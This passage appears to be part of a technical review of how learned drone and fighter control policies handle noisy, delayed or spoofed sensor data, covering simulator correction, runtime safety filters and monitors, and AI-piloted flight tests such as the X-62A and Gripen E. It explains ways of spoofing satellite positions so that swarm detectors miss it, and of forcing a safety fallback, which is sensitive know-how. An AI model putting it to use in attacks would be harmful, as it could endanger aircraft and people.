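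A separate experiment trained rehearsal agents by self-play and tested them on 30 maps. They beat MicroPhantom in many games that the initial policy had drawn, but won only 12 to 14 of every 300 games against MentalSeal. Banerjee attributes this partly to short training, since the first three of the four stages had at most 1,500 games each. MicroRTS hides distant units but reports visible ones accurately, so the results don't show whether rehearsal would help against noise or decoys.

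### Correcting the simulator with measured errors

Randomisation requires designers to guess the range of sensor errors, but Swift's designers measured the errors directly. They flew a policy trained on exact data around a real track, using external motion-capture cameras to supply the drone's true position, while recording the estimates from its onboard camera and motion sensors. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in all, showed how the estimates differed from the truth around the track.

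The team fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the errors in position, velocity and attitude. Unlike independent noise, the new errors this model can generate persist and drift as the real ones do. The team also corrected the simulated physics, then trained the policy for 20 million steps beyond the original 100 million.

In simulation, the team compared Swift with a policy trained on exact data, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. All four finished the track with exact observations and simple physics. With realistic observation errors or more accurate aerodynamics, Swift finished, with slightly slower laps, but the others couldn't complete a lap.

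The test favoured Swift because the observation errors came from the same model it had trained on. When the other methods also received that model, they completed more of the track, though only Swift finished reliably. The result shows how much a realistic error model can help, but it doesn't rule out domain randomisation with better-chosen ranges.

Swift then won 15 of 25 real races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. It received no information about its opponent, so it couldn't avoid a collision or take fewer risks when it was ahead.

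Kaufmann and colleagues note that the measured errors depend on the track, the drone and its sensors, and that a change in lighting could make the system fail. A military designer could collect similar data by flying against friendly aircraft that record their true positions. The data would cover tracking errors against those aircraft, but not against an enemy with different jammers and decoys.

### Correcting a simulator that leaves things out

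Some simulators leave out part of the state. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, trained policies for a two-legged NAO robot in a simulator that represents it as a moving point, with a position and velocity but no legs. A steady robot and one about to stumble after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need different actions. A correction based only on current position and velocity would be the same for both, so it has to use the robot's history.

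The ASTRA method starts with recordings of the real robot. For each recorded step, it sets the simulator to the matching simplified state, applies the same action and compares the simulator's next state with the robot's. A recurrent network learns to correct the difference from the history of states and actions. The network also learns to predict the reward and its own next memory state, which encourages the memory to retain task-relevant information. The policy then trains in the corrected simulator, with the network's memory as its input.

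The researchers tested ASTRA on the real robot, which had slipping feet, delayed actuators and a noisy camera. The two tasks were to walk through a maze without touching the walls and to kick a ball into a goal. COMPASS and NAS are existing methods.

| Training method | Maze success | Goals scored |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected simulator | 27% | 7% |
| Random changes to actions | 33% | 12% |
| COMPASS, broader randomisation | 50% | 40% |
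| NAS, correction that predicts only the next state | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

Each figure averages three training runs with 20 trials each. The ball-kicking results for COMPASS and NAS varied so much between runs that their order is uncertain. In the maze, extra caution improved the result. On their successful runs, the last three methods took longer routes than the first two, probably because cutting corners works for a point but not for a walking robot.

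Memory alone was not enough in another experiment, in which simulated humanoids were trained in a very simplified simulator and transferred to a more detailed one. Every policy had a recurrent network, but humanoids whose policies were trained without a learned correction fell within 63 steps. Of the methods compared, ASTRA kept the humanoids up longest, though fine-tuning a policy on data from the detailed simulator also worked well in this extreme case.

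ASTRA needs a known way to convert the real state into the simplified one, and Deng and colleagues warn that history may not make up for a simulator that omits too much. ASTRA also needs real data. For the maze, the team recorded 50 runs and made 200 by rotating and shifting them. Combat recordings would show how opponents responded to the policy flying at the time, but opponents could respond differently to a new policy.

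### Racing drones since Swift

Later racing drones depend less on measuring equipment than Swift did. In April 2025, the Delft drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi that banned external tracking, and beat three human champions in knockout races. It used a single camera and motion sensors, and reached about 100 km/h. In one flight, it completed the track even though half of its images were corrupted.

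The Delft team had no motion capture to measure the drone's true position, so they calculated where the gates should have appeared in each image if the drone's position estimates were right, and compared that with where they did appear. This let them correct the camera's mounting angle, which could shift after a crash or repair. In ten simulated tests with errors of up to 2° on each axis, the method reduced the average error to between 0.1° and 0.7°. The method requires gates of known size, shape and position, so an enemy aircraft could not serve as the reference.

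*SkyDreamer* (2025) trains a drone policy that acts directly on camera images, without a separate position estimate. According to the paper, earlier policies of this kind relied on computers outside the drone and flew with limited thrust, while its own runs entirely on board. Training on images exposes the policy to the limits of what the camera can see, so it doesn't have to treat an uncertain position estimate as exact.

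Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones. In January 2026, world champion Minchan Kim won five races to four against a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race and failed to recover.

Racing also becomes tactical when drones have to respond to each other. The Delft drone flew well on imperfect information, but it couldn't detect other drones and crashed into one in a four-drone race. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that learned to race against others and then flew against a human pilot without further training. But 42 motion-capture cameras tracked the drones up to 400 times a second, so the policy's information was close to perfect. Neither result shows that a policy can respond to opponents when its information is imperfect, which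 a tactical policy in combat would have to do.

Training can also reduce delay by doing in advance some of the computation a planner would otherwise do in flight. Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, compared a planner that reasons about its opponent's responses with a faster one that doesn't. The first did better at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at high speeds because it took too long to compute. A learned version of the first planner needed less time and beat both, in simulation and on real drones.

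### A guarantee and its key condition

Hu and colleagues' bound on the sim-to-real gap applies to a training rule that differs from domain randomisation. The rule doesn't maximise the average result. It chooses the policy that falls least short of the best possible one in the worst simulator of a set:

$$\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Theta \in \mathcal{E}} \big[V^{\pi}(\Theta) - V^{*}(\Theta)\big]$$

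Here $V$ is a cost, $\Theta$ is one simulator and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of simulators. The worst simulator stays the same for the whole task, whereas adversarial training on false observations lets an adversary choose new errors at every step.

The bound grows with the square root of the task's length, so a task of 10,000 steps can have about ten times the total gap of a task of 100 steps, but only a tenth of the gap per step. The gap per step can shrink because a policy with memory can gradually identify which simulator matches reality. Hu and colleagues also prove that square-root growth is unavoidable in general, so no other training rule could have a much better guarantee for long tasks.

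The proof requires the real world to be one of the simulators in the set. Each simulator has fixed equations for how the state changes and how the sensors measure it, plus Gaussian noise. An adaptive opponent fits none of them, because it chooses its moves in response to the policy. Even if the policy works out how the opponent has behaved so far, the opponent can change its behaviour.

An unmodelled sensor fault also breaks the condition. A frozen sensor repeats an old reading and a decoy adds a target that doesn't exist, so neither produces a measurement of the true state plus random noise. Even a constant bias is a problem. A designer could add it to the state, but the theorem assumes that every part of the state would decay without control, and a constant bias stays the same.

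The north-or-south problem shows how much a policy can lose when the real sensor is outside the set of simulators, although the problem isn't a linear system. If the set contains only sensors that are at least 80% accurate, trusting the sensor is the best choice in every simulator, so the worst-case gap is zero. The enemy that reverses 30% of the reports leaves the sensor only 66% accurate, and the policy that trusts it scores 0.14 less than scouting would.

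The designer could widen the set to include accuracies from 50% to 100%. Under the rule, the designer would then choose a policy that relies on the sensor 40% of the time and scouts otherwise. Against this enemy, the gap falls from 0.14 to about 0.06, but the score with a perfect sensor also falls, from 1 to 0.88. Widening the set has a similar drawback in domain randomisation.

### The methods compared

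| Method | Information fault it addresses | Cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Noise, gaps and delay within the chosen ranges | Caution, and unstable training if the ranges are too wide | At the shortest radio range, a team trained with 20% of messages missing scored 68.7, against 1.5 for one trained with every message |
| Memory | Random noise, short gaps and predictable delay | Larger inputs or a network that is harder to train | Eight observations instead of one raised a dogfighting score from 44.2 to 70.5 at noise level 20 |
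| Critic with the true state | Hidden information that makes it hard to assign credit | Noisy updates, and true data needed throughout training | On one of Banerjee's maps, the average reward rose from 126 to 933 |
| Teacher and student | Hidden information that the student can infer | A second stage of training, and a possible imitation gap | Imitation scored 0.96 in a maze, against 0.09 for reinforcement learning alone |
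| Rehearsal | Opponents hidden from view | An extra prediction network | Small further gains on three of Banerjee's maps and a larger, less certain one on the fourth |
| Simulator correction | Measured sensor errors and missing dynamics | Real recordings, often with accurate reference positions | Swift won 15 of 25 races against human champions |
| Worst-case training over a set of simulators | Uncertainty about fixed dynamics and sensors | Caution, and no guarantee if reality is outside the set | A proof for stable linear systems |

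## Safeguards that act during operation

Training prepares a policy only for the kinds of fault that its designers put in the simulator. Runtime assurance uses separate software to check the policy in flight and intervene if necessary. A monitor tracks an unverified controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one if the aircraft gets close to danger. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as a working example. There the unverified controller is the human pilot, and the system takes over when necessary to stop the aircraft hitting the ground.

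When a learned policy takes the pilot's place, designers can add safeguards that check the incoming information, estimate how wrong it might be, restrict or replace the policy's action, and switch to a simple manoeuvre or hand control to a person.

### Consistency checks

The simplest check compares each sensor reading with a predicted value. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), the widely used drone autopilot PX4 ignores any reading too far from the value it predicted, and treats a long run of rejected readings as a sign of spoofing or a sensor fault.

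Checking each position reading against a prediction catches a sudden jump but can miss a slow drift, because each accepted reading also shifts the next prediction. Suppose the check rejects readings more than 5 metres from the prediction. A false position that drifts by 10 centimetres a second could pass every time and be 60 metres out after ten minutes. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that such checks raise no alarm until the accumulated drift is large.

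Comparing different sensors is a stronger test. Drones in a swarm can measure the distances between them by radio and compare these with their satellite positions. If an enemy spoofs one drone, its reported position no longer fits the measured distances. But Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, point out that this fails when the spoofer shifts every drone by the same amount $b$:

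$$\|(x_i + b) - (x_j + b)\| = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

If an attack shifts all reported positions by the same amount, the distances between them stay the same, so no detector that uses only relative positions can find it. In simulations, one published detector flagged a slow shift of this kind 1.7% of the time, below its 5% false-alarm rate.

To detect the shift, some of the drones need a position reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. These references can also drift, which can mask an attack. For an attack that began a quarter of the way through the flight, Park and Yoo found that the slowest detectable shift was about 2.7 times the reference's drift rate, plus 1.3 centimetres a second for noise. A reference that drifts 1 centimetre a second would mask shifts slower than about 4 centimetres a second, or 12 metres in five minutes.

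With good references, the swarm could also work out its true position, with a median error of 0.39 metres after spoofing had shifted the satellite-derived positions by about 10 metres. However, errors shared by the references could again defeat the detector.

If all the drones' position readings shift by the same amount, the harm depends on the task. The drones would still keep the right distance from each other, but the swarm could cross a boundary or fly into a hill.

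### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of detector learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the data differ from it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. Its main score is the probability that a detector rates a faulty moment as more suspicious than a normal moment at the same point in the episode, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the best-scoring detector for four of the nine faults. The last column gives the false alarms when the detector is set to catch 95% of faulty moments.

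| Fault | Score | Average steps before alarm (maximum 334) | Normal moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Missing inputs | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 45.3 | 51% |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 322.8 | 85% |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading that was correct a moment earlier. A convincing decoy would probably be hard to detect for a similar reason, since its track moves like a real aircraft's. The results come from one simple task, but the difference between faults is very large.

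A more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and teach operators to ignore alerts.

### Safety filters and wider margins

A safety filter checks the policy's action whether or not anything has raised an alarm. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(s)$, which is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows an action only if

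$$h(s_{k+1}) \geq (1-\eta)\,h(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the present state, $s_{k+1}$ is the predicted next state, and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\eta$ is 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth at each step, so an aircraft that starts safe stays safe.

The guarantee depends on the filter having the aircraft's true state. When it has only an estimate, it can keep a wider margin or choose an action that is safe for every state the aircraft might be in. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared these approaches on a simulated quadrotor flying around an obstacle. With an ordinary filter, the quadrotor broke a safety limit in 17.7% of 1,000 flights at one of the higher levels of estimation error.

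A filter that required safety in every possible state had no violations, but 2% of flights ran out of time. Such filters can work poorly near obstacles, because the right way around differs between the possible positions. This one also took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary filter. The researchers' own filter uses a neural network to set the margin according to the size of the possible error. It had no violations or timeouts and took 0.6 milliseconds per step, but it has no formal guarantee.

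They also tested their filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials with their filter, compared with seven of ten with the ordinary one. But they had set the filter's error limit to cover both faults, which designers can do only for faults they anticipate.

### Keeping small drones apart

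A filter can change the policy's observations instead of its actions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, July 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation of delivery drones whose satellite-derived positions were wrong.

In each episode, about 65 drones fly fixed routes that cross and merge. Once a second, each drone's policy slows it by 2.57 metres a second, holds its speed, or speeds it up by the same amount. The simulator counts a near mid-air collision when two drones come within 100 metres of each other. The policy was trained on exact positions.

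In the fault model, each drone observes

$$o = (1-R)\,s + R\,\xi$$

where $s$ is the true traffic state, $\xi$ is a false one and $R$ is the severity of the fault. The false state can differ from the true one by up to 60 metres in each position coordinate and 2 metres a second in speed, so at $R = 0.5$ the errors reach half those amounts. An adversary picks $\xi$ to hide danger, by making the drones appear farther apart and less likely to converge. Their headings stay correct.

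Both filters assume a severity, $R_{\max}$, and calculate the most dangerous traffic state consistent with the observation. At $R_{\max} = 0.7$, a drone could be 42 metres from its reported position along each axis, so two drones that appear to be 150 metres apart, one directly east of the other, could be only 66 metres apart.

The action filter tests the three possible speed changes against a control barrier function in this worst case and selects the permitted change closest to the policy's output. The observation filter gives the policy the worst case as input and uses the action it outputs. The table gives near mid-air collisions per episode for the observation filter at $R_{\max} = 0.7$.

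| Severity $R$ | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The observation filter cut near mid-air collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode across all the levels tested. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. The action filter made almost no difference.

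Zongo and Wei attribute this result to the barrier function considering only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer period. Replacing one action can spoil the sequence. The result doesn't show that action filters are generally worse, because this one used a hand-designed rule and had only three actions to choose from. An action filter's actions can also be proved safe if its assumptions hold, whereas the observation filter depends on the policy to respond well.

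The observation filter's main drawback occurs with exact data, when it makes traffic look closer than it is. Near mid-air collisions then rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. The policy also slows down more often, which can delay deliveries, although the study did not measure the delays.

With $R_{\max}$ set to 0.1, the filter gave little protection once $R$ reached 0.25, and with $R_{\max}$ set to 1.0 it caused more false alarms. Spoofing could exceed any assumed limit. If it made two drones appear 200 metres farther apart than they were, a correction of 84 metres would leave most of the error.

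### Training for the same task

The alternative is to prepare the policy during training. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, did this for the same task with a fault model called R-contamination. Here $R$ is a probability. At each step, the policy receives the true state $S$ with probability $1-R$, and otherwise receives

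$$\tilde{S} = S - \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate of the state's value and $\kappa$ is the largest error allowed in each number. The formula changes every number by its full limit, in the direction that lowers the estimated value. This replaces a slow search for the most harmful false observation with a single calculation.

The policy first trains on exact data and then on contaminated data. One penalty discourages it from acting differently on true and false observations. A second keeps its behaviour on exact data close to that of the original policy. Without the second penalty, near mid-air collisions were frequent even with exact data.

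With exact data, the original and retrained policies were about equally safe. The original had almost no near mid-air collisions up to $R \approx 0.25$, and the retrained one had almost none up to $R \approx 0.35$. At $R = 0.95$, the original had about 18 per episode and the retrained one had about 5.

These counts can't show whether training or filtering works better, because the fault models differ. A policy trained on exact data had about 18 near mid-air collisions per episode at $R = 0.95$ in this study, but 0.67 at $R = 1$ in the filtering study. R-contamination in this study lowers the estimated value, which should usually make traffic look closer, while the adversary in the filtering study makes traffic look farther away.

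The filter works with an existing policy and can handle a persistent error, as long as the error stays within the assumed limit. The training method needs no estimate of the fault's severity during flight and showed no clear loss of safety with exact data. But it draws each second's fault independently, while a real spoofer may first match the genuine signal and then slowly pull the reported position away. Zongo and colleagues expect their policy's advantage to shrink against such an attack. Zongo and Wei suggest that filtering and training would complement each other, but did not test them together.

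### A filter that uses the same false position

A safety filter that calculates from a false position can approve an unsafe action. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, demonstrated this with a real quadrotor drone that had to stay within 3 metres of the centre of a test area along each axis. They falsified one position reading in four ways, and the drone left the area in three of the four tests with an ordinary safety filter running. In one of them, the false reading was a quarter of the true value, so a drone at the 3-metre boundary would appear to be 0.75 metres from the centre.

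Their improved filter receives two copies of each position and velocity reading and assumes that at most one of the eight is false. It ignores each reading in turn and works out which states are possible given the others. It then discards states that conflict with the drone's recent movements and allows only commands that are safe in all the remaining states. If no command qualifies, it orders the drone to stop. With this filter, the drone stayed within the boundary in all four tests. However, the second set of readings was a copy of the first, so the flights tested the filter's logic but not whether two real sensors would fail separately.

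*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves how much independent information a monitor needs when it intervenes only once the system is near danger. If an enemy controls $q$ measurements, the monitor must still be able to calculate the safety-relevant quantity after any $2q$ measurements are removed. With three direct readings of a position, one of them false, the monitor can rely on the two that agree, but with only two readings it can't tell which is false. When the condition fails, an enemy can make a safe path and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, so a better detector would not help.

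The proof concerns mobile networks, where an attacker can control handsets but not the counters inside a base station. In one example, adding three trusted counters let the monitor tolerate six false measurements instead of two. On an aircraft, the equivalent of a trusted counter might be a sensor that the enemy can't influence from outside. Encryption alone isn't enough, because a sensor can accurately report a decoy's echo over an encrypted link.

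A monitor can also keep the system safe when there are too few genuine readings by allowing for every state that fits the data, as Tan and colleagues' filter does. But an enemy can exploit this caution. Al-Eryani shows that an attacker who can push the system close enough to danger can trigger the fallback at will. In combat, an enemy could make an aircraft abandon its attack this way.

Extra sensors help less when they can fail together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the failure of a shared processor or power supply can disable a policy and its safeguards together.

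### Fallback controllers and safety pilots

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for a quadrotor, but a fighter has to keep moving. A wings-level climb might suit it better because it relies mainly on the aircraft's own instruments. A fallback that steers away from an enemy still requires knowing the enemy's position. *Physical AI* adds that the switch must happen early enough for the fallback to work, and that the rules for returning control must prevent repeated switching.

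In April 2026, the US Air Force tested safety rules for autonomous aircraft on the X-62A in the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme. The rules were meant to stop an autonomous vehicle from exceeding limits set by its users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The programme also put a third-party agent on the aircraft and added chips for processing sensor data. It ran alongside HAVE HEAT, in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept a real aircraft.

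The Air Force announced both programmes in August but has released no figures on how often the rules intervened or how well they worked with false data. The effect of false data depends largely on which limits the rules enforced. An aircraft can check a minimum altitude with its own instruments, but it needs an accurate track of another aircraft to keep a set distance from it.

A safety pilot is often the last safeguard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which runtime assurance prevents collisions and a pilot can take control at any time. The pilot can look outside, feel an unexpected turn and compare the flight with the test plan.

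A pilot may have very little time to intervene. An AI-controlled F-16 flew at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). At that speed, an aircraft covers about 740 metres in the three seconds a pilot might need to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Two such aircraft flying head-on would close by nearly 1.5 kilometres in the same time.

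A false track is also harder to notice than a dangerous manoeuvre, because it can look just like a real track on a display. When the drone interceptor's detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft, its human operators made the same mistake. Beyond visual range, a pilot can't check a track by looking out of the cockpit and would need a separate sensor to find the error.

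## What flight tests on real aircraft have shown

Since December 2022, AI agents have flown full-size fighters with safety pilots aboard, and more recently uncrewed combat drones. The flights show that agents trained in simulators can manoeuvre real aircraft safely. They provide much less evidence about how agents perform with poor information, because in the early flights the agents didn't have to find or track their opponents with sensors. Most of the public record comes from press releases and briefings by the companies and armed forces involved, which chose what to publish.

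### Simulated opponents in December 2022

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that AI agents flew the X-62A twelve times between 1 and 16 December 2022. Two programmes shared the aircraft, and engineers could switch between their software in minutes. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, practised dogfighting, and agents from AFRL's own programme flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range.

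All the opponents were simulated. A simulated aircraft returns no radar echo and gives off no heat, so an agent can learn about it only from the program that creates it, which has its exact position. Testers could add sensor errors before passing the position on, but AFRL doesn't mention any. The flights could therefore test the agents' manoeuvres without testing their sensing.

According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four developers supplied the ACE agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The engagements used varied starting conditions and simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. He did not describe the differences, but called them normal for a move from virtual to live flight.

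Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a later account by one of the company's engineers, reports that pilots in early test flights found the agent closed in too aggressively when trying to get a gun shot. They suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, the engineers added it to the training, and the agent's precision and safety improved in the next tests. Pilots could see this fault from the cockpit, and the engineers corrected it without changing the agent's inputs. A policy that relies too heavily on its data would be harder to notice in the same tests, because the data were good.

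### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks fighting an F-16 with a human pilot. Defense News (2024) reports that it flew defensively at first, then moved on to attacks, and that it began some engagements at a disadvantage. According to the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during a dogfight.

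The agents flew against a real F-16 but did not use sensors to track it. Search, an experimental test pilot, writes that the agent received the data it needed from the adversary itself. An enemy would not report its own position in this way. Search adds that the X-62A had not yet been used with real sensors, in contested conditions or against "non-cooperative adversaries".

Even these data can't have been perfect, because an aircraft measures its own position with some error and needs time to send it. The figure of 1,200 miles an hour is probably the combined speed of two aircraft flying towards each other. If each flew at half that speed, an uncorrected delay of half a second would put the opponent's reported position about 130 metres from its true one. The teams presumably kept the delay short or corrected for it. The agents may have coped with some error, but the official accounts don't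 give the age or accuracy of the data, so nobody outside the programme can tell how much.

The F-16's conventional flight control software also did part of the flying. According to Search, the ACE agents moved the stick, rudder and throttle, and the flight control system turned those commands into movements of the control surfaces. The system also stabilised the F-16, which is unstable without it, leaving the agents to handle the manoeuvring.

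Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights, citing classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI's account gives the requirements its agents had to meet before flying, but not the results of the flights. The agents were expected to kill their opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and die in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The requirements also included rules such as staying above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

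Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Defense News also counts 21, between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights began. Shield AI says it changed its agents from one flight to the next, so the flights were not repeated trials of one policy. This is a good way to improve agents, but it makes it harder to measure how well any one version performed.

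The ACE flights also could not show how much a policy depended on good information. Search writes that every team had to use a fixed observation, so no team could fly one agent with the opponent's exact state and another with a radar track. One team, from the Air Force and MIT, flew a liquid time-constant network, a type of recurrent network. A network with memory could in principle bridge gaps in sensor data, but this was hardly necessary when the opponent was supplying its own position.

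### A Gripen that used its own sensors

On 28 May 2025, a Swedish Gripen E fighter flew for the first time under the control of Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Executives told Defense News (2025) that integrating the agent had taken six months and that it also avoided flight paths that could have led to an unfavourable dogfight at closer range.

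On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the targeting data, while the weapons were simulated. Centaur's data would therefore have contained some of the noise, gaps and delay that ACE's arrangement avoided.

To test Centaur's robustness, the testers also disabled the command-and-control data and varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). Such data reach a fighter from outside, for example from a ground station or another aircraft. This is the only flight covered here in which testers are known to have deliberately cut off an agent's information.

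The test is relevant to lost messages, but Saab did not publish scores with and without the command-and-control data. The effect of losing the data would depend on what Centaur's own sensors were detecting at the time. If they were already tracking the Gripen D, the data may have added very little, just as the simulated quadrotor performed almost as well when it missed single camera readings of a target already in the centre of its image. Removing the data before the sensors had found the opponent would be a harder test, because Centaur would then have to search for it.

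Helsing (2025) confirms that Centaur uses self-play reinforcement learning. Whether this training prepared Centaur to search or hide depends on what each side could observe in the simulator.

### Navy drones and missile evasion

A US Navy test on 11 December 2025 again used simulated opponents. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes how Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, flew two BQM-177A drones, which the Navy normally uses as targets. The drones received orders from a virtual F/A-18 to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated aircraft approached.

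The Navy called this test its first mission by a fully autonomous aircraft "beyond the visual range" of the remote-control operator. The phrase means that the operator on the ground couldn't see the drone, not that the drone found a distant enemy with its sensors. The test combined real flying and coordination with information from software.

On 23 February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had flown the X-62A in a missile-evasion test called HAVE REMY. The aviation news site The Aviationist quotes the company as saying that test pilot students flew the agents through more than 100 test points, "demonstrating robust sim-to-real transfer". A test point is one planned condition, and a single flight can include several. The agents had trained on billions of simulated missions.

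Lockheed Martin did not say where the agent got its information about the missile. Testers would be very unlikely to fire a real missile at an aircraft with people aboard, so the missile was probably simulated in flight as well as in training. If the agent received the missile's exact position in both cases, the flights could show excellent transfer from simulation without testing how the agent handles sensing errors. A real crew has to learn about a missile from warning sensors, which may miss the launch or raise a false alarm.

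HAVE REMY also tested monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Engineers used data from the flights to correct the simulator, and could send an updated agent back to the aircraft within hours. Correcting the simulator should help with any fault that appears in flight, as it did for the racing drone Swift, but it can't account for a sensor that wasn't used in the flight.

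### Intercepts with live infrared data

The X-62A's agents began using a real sensor in April 2026, in the HAVE HEAT tests. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38, a crewed training jet. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, whose infrared sensor detects other aircraft by their heat. An agent used the sensor's data to fly the X-62A into position for an intercept.

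Lockheed Martin describes HAVE HEAT as a move from simulated target data to live sensor data. That was new for the X-62A, although Centaur had used the Gripen's sensors against a real aircraft ten months earlier. HAVE HEAT is still better documented, because a count of its intercepts is available. An infrared sensor measures direction well but not distance directly, so an agent that relies on one has to act on data of uneven quality. Lockheed Martin's agent made 27 intercepts, which shows that it could do so repeatedly.

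The number of attempts is missing, so the success rate can't be calculated from the count. An intercept here means reaching a suitable position, which is easier than achieving a hit. The T-38 was a single live target, and the company doesn't mention any decoys, flares or deliberate gaps in the data, or describe how hard the T-38 tried to escape.

According to Lockheed Martin, the pod tracked the T-38 and fed data to the agent. If the agent received a finished track, other software had already detected the target and associated the detections with it. The agent would still have had to cope with an inaccurate or interrupted track, but it might not have had to search for the target or decide which of several detections was real. The drone interceptor failed at that last task when it chased a bird or another aircraft.

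If the T-38 recorded its true position, engineers could also use the flight data to build a sensor-error model like Swift's for training. The model would cover only a T-38 in the weather over one test range.

The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that a radar and a modern data link are next for the aircraft. In August 2024, the Air Force requested a radar that agents could control directly, including in ways a human operator could not. Such a radar would let a policy decide where to look, much like sending the scout in the north-or-south problem. But the policy would learn to do this only if its simulator hid the opponent until the radar found it.

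### VENOM and the fog and friction of war

The X-62A is a one-off, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted several standard F-16s under the VENOM programme. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot can pass control to the agent and take it back with a switch. The conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

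DARPA presents the flights as a test of this equipment and gives no results for the agent's tactics. VENOM is relevant to poor information mainly because it would let an agent use the aircraft's operational sensors. Search describes a plan to build the agent's observation from them. They may include a radar, an infrared sensor and a receiver that warns of enemy radars, none of which supplied inputs to the ACE agents.

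VENOM aircraft will fly tests for DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which concerns multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Search lists partial observability and uncertainty among the conditions AIR plans to study, along with concept drift, in which patterns a model learned in training stop being true. These conditions resemble the noisy, late or false information that perfect-information simulators leave out.

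James Valpiani, then AIR's programme manager, said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". In military usage, fog means uncertainty about what is happening, and friction means everything that goes wrong in carrying out a plan. He said AIR aimed to answer those questions, so the VENOM flights had not yet answered them.

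### Saab's agents and a pair of combat drones

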